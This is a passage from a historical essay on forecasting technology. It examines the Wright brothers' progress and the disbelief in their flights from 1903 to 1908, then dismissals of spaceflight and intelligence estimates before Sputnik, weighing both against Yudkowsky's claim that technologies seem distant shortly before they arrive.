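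The brothers then built a better tunnel, a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end. They made the measuring balance from bicycle-spoke wire and hacksaw blade. It compared the force on each model wing with the force on a flat plate in the same stream of air, so they did not need to know the exact wind speed. In a little over two months they tested more than 200 wing shapes. They found that long, narrow wings lift better than short, broad ones, and that the deep curves other experimenters favoured were inefficient.

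The Wrights used these results in their 1902 glider, whose wingspan was six times the width of its wings instead of three. Kelly puts its efficiency at about twice that of any earlier glider, so it could have flown with less than half the power. They made more than a thousand glides that September and October, some longer than 600 feet.

The Wrights added a fixed tail to correct the problem with wing warping, but about one glide in fifty ended with a wing spinning into the sand. Orville worked out one night that when the glider slid sideways, the tail made the turn worse. He proposed making the tail movable, and Wilbur suggested connecting it to the warping wires so that the pilot would have one fewer control to manage.

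With reliable figures, the brothers could calculate how much power they needed. In December 1902 they asked nearly a dozen companies for an engine of eight horsepower weighing no more than 200 pounds. None offered a suitable one, so they built their own with their mechanic, Charlie Taylor. It weighed 170 pounds with its accessories and gave about twelve horsepower after running for a minute or two. The extra power let them add 150 pounds to strengthen the machine. They designed each propeller blade as a wing moving in a spiral, and by their own account the propellers turned about two-thirds of the engine's power into useful work.

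The Wrights learned long afterwards that an engine the size of theirs should have produced about twice the power. Their efficient wings and propellers made up for the shortfall, so a forecaster who followed only the progress of engines would have missed much of what made the flight possible.

### How the brothers' view moved

| Date | What the Wrights knew | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| May 1900 | Other people's published results | Wilbur believes that flight is possible |
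| August 1901 | Lift far below the tables, unreliable control | Not for fifty years, as Wilbur later recalled |
| December 1901 | Their own figures for over 200 wing shapes | Unsure whether to build another glider |
| October 1902 | A controllable glider and over a thousand glides | They can build a successful powered machine |
| October 1903 | A powered machine almost ready to test | It is their turn to try |

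The entry for 1900 comes from Wilbur's first letter to Chanute, quoted in On Verticality, where he called himself "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". His confidence fell when the evidence was bad and recovered when it improved. By the autumn of 1902, fourteen months before the flight, both brothers believed they could do it. This counts against the insensitivity claim for the inner circle, although it agrees with Yudkowsky's concession that insiders can sometimes predict confidently a year or two ahead.

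The remark of 1901 does fit his description of an expert who cannot see how to do something and so estimates that it will take many years. Wilbur was right that the existing knowledge was inadequate but wrong about how long it would stay so, because he did not foresee that he and Orville could replace the tables in one autumn using a wind tunnel made from a wooden box and a fan. An outsider who heard "fifty years" could have correctly inferred that the state of the art in August 1901 was inadequate, but would have learned almost nothing about when powered flight would arrive.

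Wilbur's gloom resembles Szilard's when he tried to withdraw his patent in December 1938. Both men had believed in their goal for years but lost heart after a run of bad results shortly before the decisive progress. A quotation from such a moment is poor evidence of what inventors usually think two years before they succeed.

### Public dismissals

Few people outside the field thought the brothers were likely to succeed. In a 1909 deposition quoted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, Wilbur recalled that people used human flight as "the standard of impossibility" and that a man who thought something could not be done would say one might as well try to fly. According to the FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness*, the *Washington Post* of Christmas Eve 1897 declared it a fact that man can't fly.

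The most famous dismissal is attributed to the British physicist Lord Kelvin: "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible." Business Jet Traveler dates it to 1895, as most lists do, and gives no source. Kelvin's documented opinion is in a December 1896 letter declining to join the Aeronautical Society. He wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation other than ballooning, and expected nothing good from the trials then under way. The letter, written seven years before the Wrights flew, is a sweeping dismissal but does not claim that flight is physically impossible.

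Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, argued in the *Independent* on 22 October 1903 that a flying machine large enough to carry a man is at a disadvantage, because doubling every dimension multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area only by four. The Wrights had met a similar problem as boys, when the bigger copies they built of a toy helicopter would not fly. Newcomb's arithmetic is correct, but a designer can look for better wings and a lighter structure instead of enlarging a small machine.

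Newcomb allowed that the twentieth century might well discover forces that would carry people between continents faster than any bird. He doubted only that anyone could build a successful flying machine from existing materials and sources of power. But the Wrights were already assembling one from wood, cloth and wire, with a petrol engine, and they flew it eight weeks after his article appeared. Rutherford made a similar qualification about atomic energy, which largely excuses him because his dismissal was true of the reactions he knew. Newcomb is therefore the clearer case of an eminent scientist being wrong.

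The *New York Times* editorial appeared on 9 October 1903, two days after a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had fallen into the Potomac. The editorial suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might need from one million to ten million years to build a machine that would really fly. This was the end of a joke about evolution that started with how long a bird might need to develop wings and worked up to a machine, but lists of bad predictions print it as a flat statement. Although the contempt was real, the number should not be scored as a forecast.

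People who retell the story can also be careless. An IFLScience article on the editorial gives 852 feet as the greatest height of the Wrights' flights that December, but 852 feet was the distance of their longest flight.

### People who expected to fly

Activity between about 1885 and 1900 led many enthusiasts to think the age of flying was close, but their hopes faded. The inventor Hiram Maxim stopped after spending $100,000, a machine funded by the French government failed, and Lilienthal and the British glider pilot Percy Pilcher died in crashes. Wilbur's despair in 1901 followed a decade in which better-known people had tried and given up.

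Langley was the most prominent optimist. In 1896 he flew an unmanned steam-powered model for more than half a mile, and the following year he wrote that the "great universal highway overhead" would soon open. The War Department then gave him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a man. Its engine produced about fifty horsepower, roughly four times the power of the Wrights' engine, but the machine crashed on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. Langley was wrong about his own aircraft, but his 1897 prediction was much closer to the truth than Kelvin's.

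Earlier optimists were much further off. Great Aviation Quotes includes an 1809 prediction by George Cayley, a British pioneer of aeronautics, who was "perfectly confident" that people would soon travel by air with their families and goods at up to 100 miles an hour. The first aeroplane flight came 94 years later. In 1863 the novelist Victor Hugo thought only a small and fairly simple technical breakthrough was missing.

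The same collection contains a dismissal that was disproved sooner than Wilbur's. In May 1782 the French astronomer Joseph de Lalande called it entirely impossible for man to rise into the air and float there, and eighteen months later two men crossed Paris in a balloon. The collection also includes a pessimistic judgment that was right. *Scientific American* said in 1860 that its editors had seen no promise of success for flying machines in the present state of knowledge, although they thought the prize justified a new effort. Powered flight came 43 years later. A collector could choose Lalande to illustrate surprises or Cayley to illustrate overpromises.

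Chanute was better informed than any of them, since he had visited the Wrights' camp and had a copy of their wind-tunnel figures. His optimism was mostly about the brothers, and he gave no date. In a letter to Wilbur of 7 October 1903, he called their latest gliding "great as a beginning" and hoped they would next turn a full circle without an engine, before trying anything more ambitious. Wilbur was less cautious and, unlike the *Times*, took the crash as evidence about Langley rather than about flight. Later that month he wrote to Chanute that Langley "has had his fling, and failed", and that it seemed to be "our turn to throw now".

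Secrecy explains little of this difference. An engineering journal printed Wilbur's Chicago lecture in December 1901 and a second lecture, on the 1902 glides, in August 1903. Newcomb and the *Times* could have read both before they wrote, but they judged the field by its most famous project, which was not the leading one.

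## Case history: disbelief in the Wright brothers' flights, 1903 to 1908

The Wright brothers first flew on 17 December 1903, and by October 1905 they had an aeroplane that could stay up for more than half an hour. Most newspapers, governments and rival inventors did not accept this until August and September 1908, when Wilbur flew near Le Mans in France and Orville flew at Fort Myer, outside Washington. Unlike Newcomb and Kelvin, who had been wrong about what people would be able to do, the doubters of 1906 were wrong about flights that had already happened.

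### The first reports

Orville's first flight lasted 12 seconds and covered about 120 feet. Five local people watched it and the three that followed. Soon after Wilbur's 59-second flight, a gust rolled the machine over and damaged it too badly to fly again that year, so the brothers could not repeat the flights for anyone who heard the news.

The brothers telegraphed their father to inform the press and refused to let the operator in Norfolk, Virginia, tell a reporter friend. In Kelly's account, the operator told him anyway. The reporter, H. P. Moore of the Norfolk *Virginian-Pilot*, could not reach an eyewitness, and his paper described a three-mile flight in a machine with a propeller underneath to lift it. Moore offered the story to 21 other newspapers. Five bought it, and two of those printed it the next morning. In Dayton, Frank Tunison, who handled news for the Associated Press, remarked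 that 57 minutes might have been a news item but 57 seconds was not. (A telegraph error had removed two seconds.)

Several magazines did believe the story. Wright Brothers History's *Collecting Wright Brother First Flight Magazines* (2025), a collector's blog post, reprints parts of their reports. *Scientific American* announced "A Successful Experiment" on 26 December, and in January *Collier's* described "A Flying Machine That Actually Flies". Both gave the distance as three miles, more than eighteen times the length of the longest real flight. The brothers issued a correction on 6 January, but errors continued. In February *The Independent* printed an article under Wilbur's name that he had not written, and he was satisfied only after a second apology.

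### Two seasons near Dayton

In 1904 the brothers moved their experiments to Huffman Prairie, a cow pasture eight miles from Dayton, beside an electric railway and two highways. They invited every Dayton and Cincinnati newspaper to watch on 23 May, asking only that reporters take no pictures and avoid sensational stories. About a dozen reporters came. The wind was too strong at first, then died away, and the machine couldn't take off from its short track without a headwind of at least eleven miles an hour. The brothers tried anyway, but the engine misfired and the machine slid off the end of the track without rising.

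A few reporters came back within days and saw a hop of between thirty and sixty feet. According to Library of America (2019), the *New York Times* reported it under the headline "Fall Wrecks Airship" and added that "great secrecy was maintained about the test", although the brothers had invited the press. None of the reporters returned.

They therefore missed the important progress. In September 1904 the brothers built a derrick whose falling 1,600-pound weight pulled the machine along its track, which let them take off in still air. They flew their first full circle on 20 September and made two five-minute flights before the season ended, though they flew for only 45 minutes in the whole year. In 1905 they separated the tail and wing controls and fitted a larger front rudder further forward, which made the machine much easier to handle. They flew 11 miles on 26 September and 24 miles on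 5 October, when the machine stayed up for 38 minutes and landed because it ran out of fuel.

Many people saw these flights. Amos Stauffer, a farmer cutting corn in the next field, glanced up now and then on 5 October and kept working. Dan Kumler, city editor of the Dayton *Daily News*, recalled in 1940 that railway passengers who had seen the Wrights in the air used to come in and ask why the paper hadn't reported it. "We just didn't believe it," he said. Luther Beard of the rival *Journal* sometimes rode the same railway as Orville and asked whether he had done anything special. Orville once replied that one of them had flown around the field for nearly five minutes, and Beard decided this was not worth printing. Kelly himself, then a young reporter running the *Journal*'s office in a nearby town, saw an item about the flights in a country weekly and felt sure it was nonsense.

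The first detailed eyewitness report came from Amos Root, who sold beekeeping supplies in Medina, Ohio. He had driven 175 miles to see the brothers and stood in front of the machine as it completed its first circle. Root (1905) published his account on 1 January in his own magazine, *Gleanings in Bee Culture*. Along with much religious and moral commentary, it gives the date of the first circle, the length of the longest flight (five minutes and four seconds) and the weight of iron on the machine's nose. Root sent a copy to the editor of *Scientific American* with permission to reprint it. When the editor said it had not arrived, Root sent another, but the editor did not use it.

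### Offers to governments

In January 1905 the brothers wrote to their congressman that they had made 105 flights the previous year and could supply the Army with machines for scouting. The Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification replied that it could not pay for experiments, although the brothers had not asked it to, and that their machine did not seem to have reached "the stage of practical operation". On 9 October, four days after the 24-mile flight, the brothers offered a machine that the Army would have to accept only if it flew at least 25 miles in trials. The Board repeated its paragraph about experiments and asked for drawings. Later that month it decided to take no further action until someone produced a machine that could fly horizontally and carry an operator.

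The Board had some reason to be wary, because it regularly heard from inventors of flying machines and perpetual motion machines. When the Army advertised for an aeroplane in December 1907, most of the 41 proposals came from cranks. But the Wrights asked for no money until their machine had flown, and an officer could have taken a train to Dayton to question the witnesses.

Other people did go to Dayton:

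| Visitor | Date | What the visitor did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. E. Capper, British Army | November 1904 | Talked with the brothers | Asked them to make his government an offer |
| Henry Weaver, Ohio manufacturer | December 1905 | Spent a day questioning witnesses | Cabled a relative in the Aéro-Club de France that the claims were true |
| Robert Coquelle, Paris daily *L'Auto* | December 1905 | Spoke to some witnesses | Cabled that it was "impossible to doubt" |
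| Arnold Fordyce, Paris daily *Le Journal* | December 1905 | Met bankers and officials who had seen flights | Took an option on one machine for a million francs |
| Commandant Bonel, French Army, with three others | March 1906 | Questioned witnesses and studied photographs | Urged the War Ministry to buy |
| Sherman Morse, *New York Herald* | November 1906 | Collected witnesses' reports | Wrote articles confirming the flights |

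None of them saw the machine fly on these visits, but all took the claims seriously. The list comes from Kelly, whose manuscript Orville checked, so it may leave out visitors who went home unconvinced. Bonel is the most persuasive case, because he had watched the French government's tests of an earlier machine fail and arrived believing that no heavier-than-air machine could fly.

Others believed the brothers without making the journey. Samuel Cabot, a wealthy Bostonian interested in aeronautics, telegraphed his congratulations on 19 December 1903. Ferdinand Ferber, a French artillery captain who built gliders, had corresponded with the brothers for years and was trying to buy an aeroplane from them by May 1905. In December 1905, Patrick Alexander read the brothers' account of the long flights to the Aeronautical Society of Great Britain in London, and the society's journal printed it as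 *Recent Experiments of the Brothers Wright* (1906).

Believing the Wrights did not lead anyone to buy their airplane. The British wanted to see a flight before agreeing to anything, the brothers wanted an agreement before they flew, and the War Office gave up in December 1906. The French ministry paid a deposit of 25,000 francs, then lost interest as the danger of war over Morocco passed, and forfeited the money. German officials admitted in 1907 that the Wrights' offer was fair, since Germany would pay nothing unless the machine performed. But they were afraid the world would laugh at them, so they gave a verbal promise instead of signing. The fire alarm in Yudkowsky's essay is meant to remove this fear of looking foolish.

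### The argument from silence

On 30 November 1905, *L'Auto* published the brothers' account of that year's flights, and the Aéro-Club debated it a month later. Frank Lahm read out the report by his relative Weaver, but only four people there seemed to believe it. The others doubted that a twelve-horsepower engine was enough, asked who was financing the brothers, and could not believe that American journalists had missed such a story.

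*The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances*, published in *Scientific American* on 13 January 1906, also argued that if the flights had happened, some reporter would have found out and told everybody. The American reporter, the editors wrote, "comes down the chimney when the door is locked in his face". Van Hare's *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (2016) quotes the article at length.

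A lack of press reports is reasonable evidence against an event that reporters would probably have covered. The argument failed here because it assumed that the press would print what it heard, and Dayton's editors had heard about the flights but had not believed them. Editors in New York and club members in Paris then took the lack of reports from Dayton as independent evidence. Some reports had also appeared. The *Daily News* reported sensational flights on 5 October 1905, a Cincinnati paper repeated the story the next day, and the 24-mile flight appeared that December in Root's *The Wright Brothers Flying Machine to Date*.

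*Scientific American* corrected itself quickly once its editors investigated. In March 1906 the brothers sent the Aero Club of America the names of seventeen witnesses. The editors sent all seventeen a list of questions, received eleven replies, and published the results on 7 April in *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906), having gone from open doubt to acceptance in less than three months. In December an editorial credited the Wrights with the first successful aeroplane.

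The Paris edition of the *New York Herald* had better evidence but handled it worse. It printed parts of Morse's articles in November 1906, and within a week an editorial called European curiosity about the machine "clouded with skepticism". On 10 February 1907 it published a long letter from Lahm, who had by then questioned witnesses in Dayton himself. An editorial in the same issue said that the Wrights were "in fact either flyers or liars" and that it is easy to say "we have flown", although three months earlier the paper's own reporter had answered the question of whether they had.

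### The flights of 1908

The brothers had not flown since 16 October 1905. Early in 1908 they agreed terms with the US Army and a French syndicate, and in April they went back to Kitty Hawk to practise, where they flew again on 6 May. Newspaper correspondents hid in the woods with field glasses because they assumed that the brothers would stop if they saw visitors. They watched several flights, including the first with a passenger. Some people still doubted the flights. When Byron Newton of the *New York Herald* later offered an article about them to a leading magazine, the editor replied that it did not "seem to qualify either as fact or fiction".

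Wilbur flew in public for the first time on 8 August, at a racecourse near Le Mans. While the crowd waited, Ernest Archdeacon, a prominent member of the Aéro-Club, explained to people in the grandstand what was wrong with the machine's design. Wilbur took off, banked into his turns, circled the field and landed after one minute and 45 seconds. He and Orville had made much longer flights in 1904, but this audience included people who built and flew aeroplanes themselves. French pilots were afraid to bank and skidded round turns with their wings level, so they could see at once how far behind they were. "We are beaten," said Léon Delagrange, one of the best of them. On 21 September Wilbur stayed up for an hour and a half.

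Orville began flying at Fort Myer on 3 September and within a week made a flight of more than an hour. On 17 September a propeller blade cracked in the air and the machine crashed, killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. Kelly notes that the death made the front pages, which the flights had not. By his account, nobody in the United States seriously doubted the Wrights after that.

### Why people doubted

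Many accounts, including Smithsonian magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*, blame the disbelief on the brothers' secrecy. Kelly objects that nobody can fly secretly over an open field beside a railway, but he understates how much the brothers wanted to avoid attention. Root had to promise to keep quiet throughout the summer of 1904, and in October 1905 the brothers asked a druggist who had watched a flight to say nothing about it. One of them told Root that the best way to keep a secret is not to let anybody know you have one, which explains how they could be secretive while flying in public view. Their secrecy does not excuse the Dayton editors, who were hearing from witnesses anyway.

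Secrecy explains the disbelief much better after October 1905. The brothers stopped flying because crowds were starting to come and might learn how the machine worked, and they did not receive their patent until May 1906. *Navigating the Air*, a book of the period, adds that their prospective buyers insisted on secrecy. If a flight of less than two minutes convinced the doubters at Le Mans, a similar flight in 1906 would probably have convinced them then.

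Wilbur Wright did not regret the secrecy. He told Chanute in January 1908 that it had given the brothers all the time they needed for negotiations. In another letter that month, he wrote that buyers were hesitating partly because they expected other inventors to catch up almost at once. Archdeacon, Ferber and the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont had encouraged that expectation by predicting that France would surpass the Wrights within three months, but two years later it had not.

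Many journalists also misunderstood what they were hearing about. Santos-Dumont had steered a powered balloon around the Eiffel Tower in 1901, so a flight around a pasture seemed minor to Beard. The *Daily News* headline in December 1903 was "Dayton Boys Emulate Great Santos-Dumont". Unlike Kumler, Beard accepted that the Wrights were flying, but he mistakenly thought it unimportant.

Specialists knew the difference between a balloon and an aeroplane, so their doubts need another explanation. The blog Observational Epidemiology (2023) argues that the Wrights were well known in the field and that secrecy mattered less than the size of their advance. *Scientific American*'s coverage supports this. In 1903 its editors accepted a reported flight of three miles, and in December 1905 they still credited the brothers with a flight of over half a mile, the most promising result so far. A month later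 they doubted a report of 24 miles, nearly fifty times as far, because they could not believe that the brothers had improved so much in two years without anybody noticing.

French experimenters also doubted the Wrights because several of them had built altered copies of the 1902 glider from Chanute's descriptions, and the copies worked badly. Some suspected Chanute of misrepresenting the original. According to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe To Fly* (2025), they concluded that the Wrights had achieved nothing significant. Their disbelief was better founded than most because they had tested the claim and it had seemed to fail.

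Past failures and false reports added to the disbelief. When the Army invited bids, an American aeronautics magazine asked why Langley's experience was not "a good guide". On 1 May 1908, the *Virginian-Pilot* reported that one of the Wrights had flown ten miles out over the ocean. Neither brother left the ground that year until five days later, so people were right to dismiss the story.

### Recognising and forecasting

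In 1901 nobody could have known when people would fly, because that depended on work the Wrights had not yet done. By 1906 they had flown, and anyone who doubted it could have checked by writing to Dayton. Failure to recognise an existing technology is therefore easier to correct than failure to forecast one, and it is weak evidence of how well people forecast. Yudkowsky claims that technologies seem distant before they arrive. The disbelief of 1906 cannot support this claim because it came after the Wrights had flown. The astonished crowd at Le Mans was also learning about something that had happened nearly five years earlier.

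Confusing the date of the first flight with the date the public saw one can also spoil the scoring of forecasts. In October 1906 *Scientific American* gave more than a column to a reader, J. C. Press, who explained why he believed that "man may fly within a few years". The first flight had taken place almost three years earlier, but his forecast was quite good if it is scored against the date when the public saw an aeroplane fly. Anyone who scores predictions about flight has to choose December 1903, October 1905 or August 1908 as the date it arrived, and should do so before seeing which forecasters come out ahead.

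People who recognised the aeroplane early did not necessarily foresee how it would be used. Chanute told a scientific meeting on 30 December 1903 that the Wrights seemed to have produced a successful flying machine. In the version printed in *Popular Science Monthly* the following March, Chanute (1904) expected it to be useful for scouting, sport and perhaps some mail. But he ruled out commercial carriers, relying on the same arithmetic of weight and wing area that Newcomb had used to argue against flight itself. He also thought that aeroplanes could not carry enough fuel for long journeys, so the North Pole might remain unexplored "a while longer". Root, who knew far less engineering, suggested that people might soon fly over the Pole and no longer need good roads or railways.

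## Case history: dismissals of spaceflight and the surprise of Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a 22-inch aluminium sphere that transmitted a radio beep from orbit. Less than twelve years later two Americans walked on the Moon. Collectors of failed predictions, including the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, have found many dismissals of spaceflight, and four come up especially often. Only one of the speakers had much to do with rockets, and each denied something different.

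| Speaker | Date | What the speaker denied | Connection with rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* editorial writer | January 1920 | That a rocket can gain speed in empty space | None known |
| Vannevar Bush, engineer | December 1945 | That a 3,000-mile rocket was near | Oversaw military research that included them |
| Richard Woolley, astronomer | January 1956 | That anyone would pay to go to the Moon, or learn much by going | None |
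| Lee de Forest, radio inventor | February 1957 | That people would ever go to the Moon and come back | None |

### Goddard and the *New York Times*

Robert Goddard, a physicist at Clark University in Massachusetts, wrote a paper for the Smithsonian Institution about rockets that could climb above the atmosphere. To prove that one had done so, he suggested crashing an uncrewed rocket carrying explosive into the dark face of the new Moon and watching for the flash through telescopes. According to Air & Space Magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor*, all the major American newspapers quoted the Smithsonian's press release, and on 12 January 1920 the *Boston Herald* announced on its front page that the rocket might hit the Moon.

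*A Severe Strain on Credulity* (1920), a *New York Times* editorial, called Goddard's rocket a practicable and promising way to reach the upper air, but objected that above the atmosphere its explosions would have nothing to push against and so could not speed it up. This is wrong, because a rocket moves forward by throwing gas backward and needs no air behind it. Newton had settled the physics more than two centuries earlier, so the mistake has little to do with forecasting.

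People who quote the editorial usually leave out its last paragraph, where the writer conceded that if the rocket gained enough speed inside the atmosphere and was aimed well enough, "it may reach the moon". The writer's remaining doubt was whether it could carry enough explosive to make a visible flash. A shortened version, which circulates as *A Severe Strain on the Credulity*, changes the famous insult. The original writer said sarcastically that it would be absurd to claim that Goddard did not understand action and reaction, and that he only seemed to lack what high schools teach. The shortened version omits the word "absurd" and presents Goddard's ignorance as fact.

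The newspaper published its correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon, as Pillar to Post (2017) recounts. StarDate quotes it as saying that it was now "definitely established that a rocket can function in a vacuum". The timing of this joke makes it look as though the newspaper had ruled out a crewed landing. A fairer date for judging Goddard's proposal is September 1959, when the Soviet probe Luna 2 became the first object from Earth to hit the Moon. That was almost forty years after the editorial, so anyone who said in 1920 that Moon rockets were decades away would have been right. Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, in 1926, flew for two and a half seconds and climbed 41 feet.

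### Bush and the 3,000-mile rocket

Bush, who had run American war research, testified to a Senate committee on 3 December 1945 that a 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible today and will be impossible for many years". He was talking about a weapon, not space travel. Historian Christopher Gainor's thesis, *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (2011), quotes the testimony and describes a less famous occasion that August, when Bush told military planners he doubted anyone could ever build a rocket like the German V-2 with a range of more than 1,000 miles. The V-2 had carried a ton of explosive about 200 miles.

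Bush gave his reasons in a 1949 book. He thought the V-2 was close to the limit for a single-stage rocket, and that adding stages would be enormously expensive. Such rockets were also inaccurate. By one 1945 estimate, a V-2 could be expected to land within ten miles of its target, and Bush did not believe anyone would trust a scarce and costly atomic bomb to a rocket that inaccurate.

These objections were sensible given the bombs of the 1940s. Gainor argues that the decisive change was in the bombs, not the rockets. By 1954 American scientists could foresee light thermonuclear weapons hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. A smaller rocket could carry such a weapon, which would destroy its target even if it missed by miles. The US Air Force made its first intercontinental missile a high priority in March 1954, and the Soviet programme started in earnest at about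 the same time. The Soviet R-7 intercontinental missile made its first successful long-range flight in August 1957.

Bush's "many years" was therefore a little under twelve, which is hard to call a mistake. He was wrong to doubt privately that anyone could ever build such a rocket, but that isn't the remark people quote. Like Rutherford's, his reasoning was sound for the methods he knew about and failed because of an invention elsewhere.

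Bush's opinion also mattered more than Rutherford's because, as an official, he could help to delay the technology he called distant. He led the boards that coordinated American military research from 1946 to 1948. When the navy and the air force considered building satellites, he discouraged the idea, and he advised the Secretary of Defense that long-range missiles would be a waste. Gainor thinks Bush's influence was real, but his own account suggests that it did not delay the missiles by many years, since they would still have had to wait for lighter bombs.

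Other well-informed people disagreed with Bush at the time, though a reader who sees only his testimony would not know it. Szilard, the physicist Philip Morrison and the chemist Harold Urey all spoke favourably of missiles with atomic warheads at the same Senate hearings. Theodore von Kármán, the leading aerodynamicist of the day, had inspected the German rocket work and reported in August 1945 that a transoceanic rocket was feasible. That November, Scientific American reported that Henry Arnold, the commanding general of the Army Air Forces, expected guided missiles that could hit a target a mile square anywhere in the world.

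### Woolley, de Forest and the Moon

Woolley made his remark at London Airport on arriving from Sydney to become Astronomer Royal. Pharos (1956), a columnist in the *Spectator*, reported on 6 January that he had called talk of interplanetary travel "utter bilge" and "rather rot", and proposed giving him a medal for it. Later accounts often date the remark to the weeks before Sputnik. A letter to Times Higher Education corrected one such account, which had also attributed the remark to a different Astronomer Royal. According to the letter, journalists had asked Woolley about flying saucers and trips to the Moon, and he replied that going to the Moon would cost as much as a major war. He knew that small satellites were on the way.

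Woolley's fuller quotation, in Watson's *Reaching for the Stars*, is nearly all about money. He did not think anybody would ever pay for space travel, and said that astronomers would learn much more if the same sum went on first-class equipment. Sputnik did not refute any of this, but the Apollo programme refuted his forecast about money when the American government began paying for a Moon landing five years after he spoke. His view that telescopes were a better buy is a value judgement, so it cannot be scored as a failed prediction. He ran an observatory, so he was an authority on telescopes and had a stake in how governments spent money on science, but he had no special knowledge of rockets. An acquaintance writing for the Adam Smith Institute's *Reasons for optimism* recalls that Woolley, asked after Sputnik whether he stood by his words, said it depended what you meant by utter bilge.

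De Forest, who had invented the vacuum tube that made modern radio possible, broadcast his views on the future over the Voice of America in February 1957. Snopes' *Did the 'Father of Radio' Say Man Would Never Reach the Moon?* (2019) reprints the Associated Press report. De Forest called a crewed trip to the Moon and back "a wild dream worthy of Jules Verne" and said it would never occur "regardless of all future scientific advances". Newcomb and Rutherford, by contrast, had allowed for discoveries they could not foresee. Apollo 11 made the trip twelve and a half years after the broadcast.

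In the same broadcast, de Forest correctly predicted that the first satellite would launch that year. He also forecast television across the oceans within ten years, using relay stations and reflections from the upper atmosphere. It arrived in five years, by satellite. He did well on the near future of electronics but badly on rockets, which he knew only as an outsider. People closer to the subject were already working on details. A June 1957 article, excerpted in Scientific American's *50, 100 & 150 Years Ago*, discussed using a pair of rockets to bring back material from the Moon without landing.

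### The warnings before Sputnik

In the spring of 1946 the air force asked Project RAND, a new research group at the Douglas Aircraft Company, whether a satellite was possible. RAND's engineers answered that existing technology was enough and proposed a multistage rocket that could put 500 pounds into orbit. The air force was given an estimate of five years and $150 million. The physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a missile with a range of 6,000 miles has to reach about 4.4 miles per second, and a satellite 5.1. Because energy rises with the square of speed, a satellite needs only about a third more energy per pound. A country able to build an intercontinental missile was therefore close to being able to launch a satellite, and a country that had launched a satellite could probably build the missile.

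The air force did not take up the idea. By 1948 its staff considered a satellite "technically, although not economically, possible". Serious plans came only with the International Geophysical Year, a research programme involving nearly 70 countries that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the Year, and the Soviet Union soon announced the same plan.

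Amy Ryan and Gary Keeley traced what American intelligence made of the Soviet plan in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (2017), an article in the CIA's own journal. The CIA also released 59 documents on the subject, covering 440 pages. The main estimates were these:

| Date | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 1954 | Richard Bissell, CIA | A small satellite is almost certainly feasible within three years, for either country |
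| December 1955 | National Intelligence Estimate | The Soviet Union could launch a simple satellite by 1958 |
| January 1956 | CIA scientific intelligence office | Late 1956 or early 1957, if the Soviet Union spares no effort |
| March 1957 | National Intelligence Estimate | The Soviet Union is able to launch one in 1957 |
| July 1957 | A Soviet scientist, in a CIA report | "This September or October" |

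Bissell's three years ended ten days before Sputnik's launch. Soviet scientists talked about their plans fairly openly. One told the Soviet press in June 1957 that the launch would come in the next few months, and that summer the Soviet magazine *Radio* published the frequencies that amateurs should listen to, near 20 and 40 megahertz.

The evidence was less clear at the time than it looks in a table. In April 1956 the CIA heard that Leonid Sedov, whom it took for the programme's lead scientist, thought the Soviet satellites might not be ready during the Geophysical Year. Analysts could not tell whether he was admitting to difficulties or trying to make the Americans relax. On 5 July 1957 Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, wrote that the evidence was too sketchy to put a probability on any date. On 30 September, four days before the launch, the agency circulated a Soviet delegate's statement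 that the satellite was still undergoing tests, which suggested that a launch was not imminent.

Ryan and Keeley had an interest in finding that their agency had succeeded. Vince Houghton, an intelligence historian at the International Spy Museum, told Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017) that he was somewhat sceptical, because agencies sometimes produce such papers to protect themselves. But the estimates date from before the launch, and Gainor, who had no such interest, found the March 1957 estimate in the National Archives and judged it accurate about the satellite.

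Later recollections deserve more suspicion. Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, said in an interview years later that by May 1957 her unit knew the launch would fall between 20 September and 4 October. That window ends on the day of the launch, and the earliest report Ryan and Keeley could find is from July and gives only the months. Page also remembered winning cases of champagne in a bet with a colonel who refused to circulate her information because he did not believe anything the Soviets said. She may well have won the bet without knowing the date as precisely as she remembered.

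The CIA's own reviewers were more careful, writing in 1958 that everybody had been very proud when the estimate came true, "yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite". The analysts had said that the Soviet Union could launch one, and it happened to do so as soon as it was able. An earlier review found that the 1957 estimate relied more on educated guesses than on hard facts. Even so, the guesses, made by outsiders about a secretive rival, were accurate to within about a year.

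This case does not fit Yudkowsky's claim that key technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive. In 1946, eleven years before Sputnik, RAND's engineers thought a satellite was five years away, so they were too optimistic if anything. A satellite was easier to forecast than atomic energy was in 1933 because it required a series of milestones but no basic discovery.

### Who was surprised

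The American public had seen the announcements but had apparently not taken them seriously. On the morning of the launch, the *New York Times* carried a front-page story about a Soviet scientist's briefing on his country's rockets, with no mention of Sputnik. Within days, newspapers accused the CIA of giving no warning. Ryan and Keeley write that Americans panicked, but their evidence comes from journalists and politicians rather than opinion polls, so it shows the mood of the press better than that of the country. The journalist Matthew Brzezinski, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Space* (2007), observed that the more the administration told people not to worry, the more alarmed the press grew.

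Members of Congress reacted according to what they had heard beforehand. Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the CIA had kept senior members completely informed. William Minshall, an Ohio congressman who had almost certainly not received the briefings, said the agency had been "asleep at the switch". The agency's files support Russell only in part. According to a memo of January 1958, they held records of eight briefings on Soviet missiles to two committees in 1956 and 1957, but none of those records mentioned the satellite estimate.

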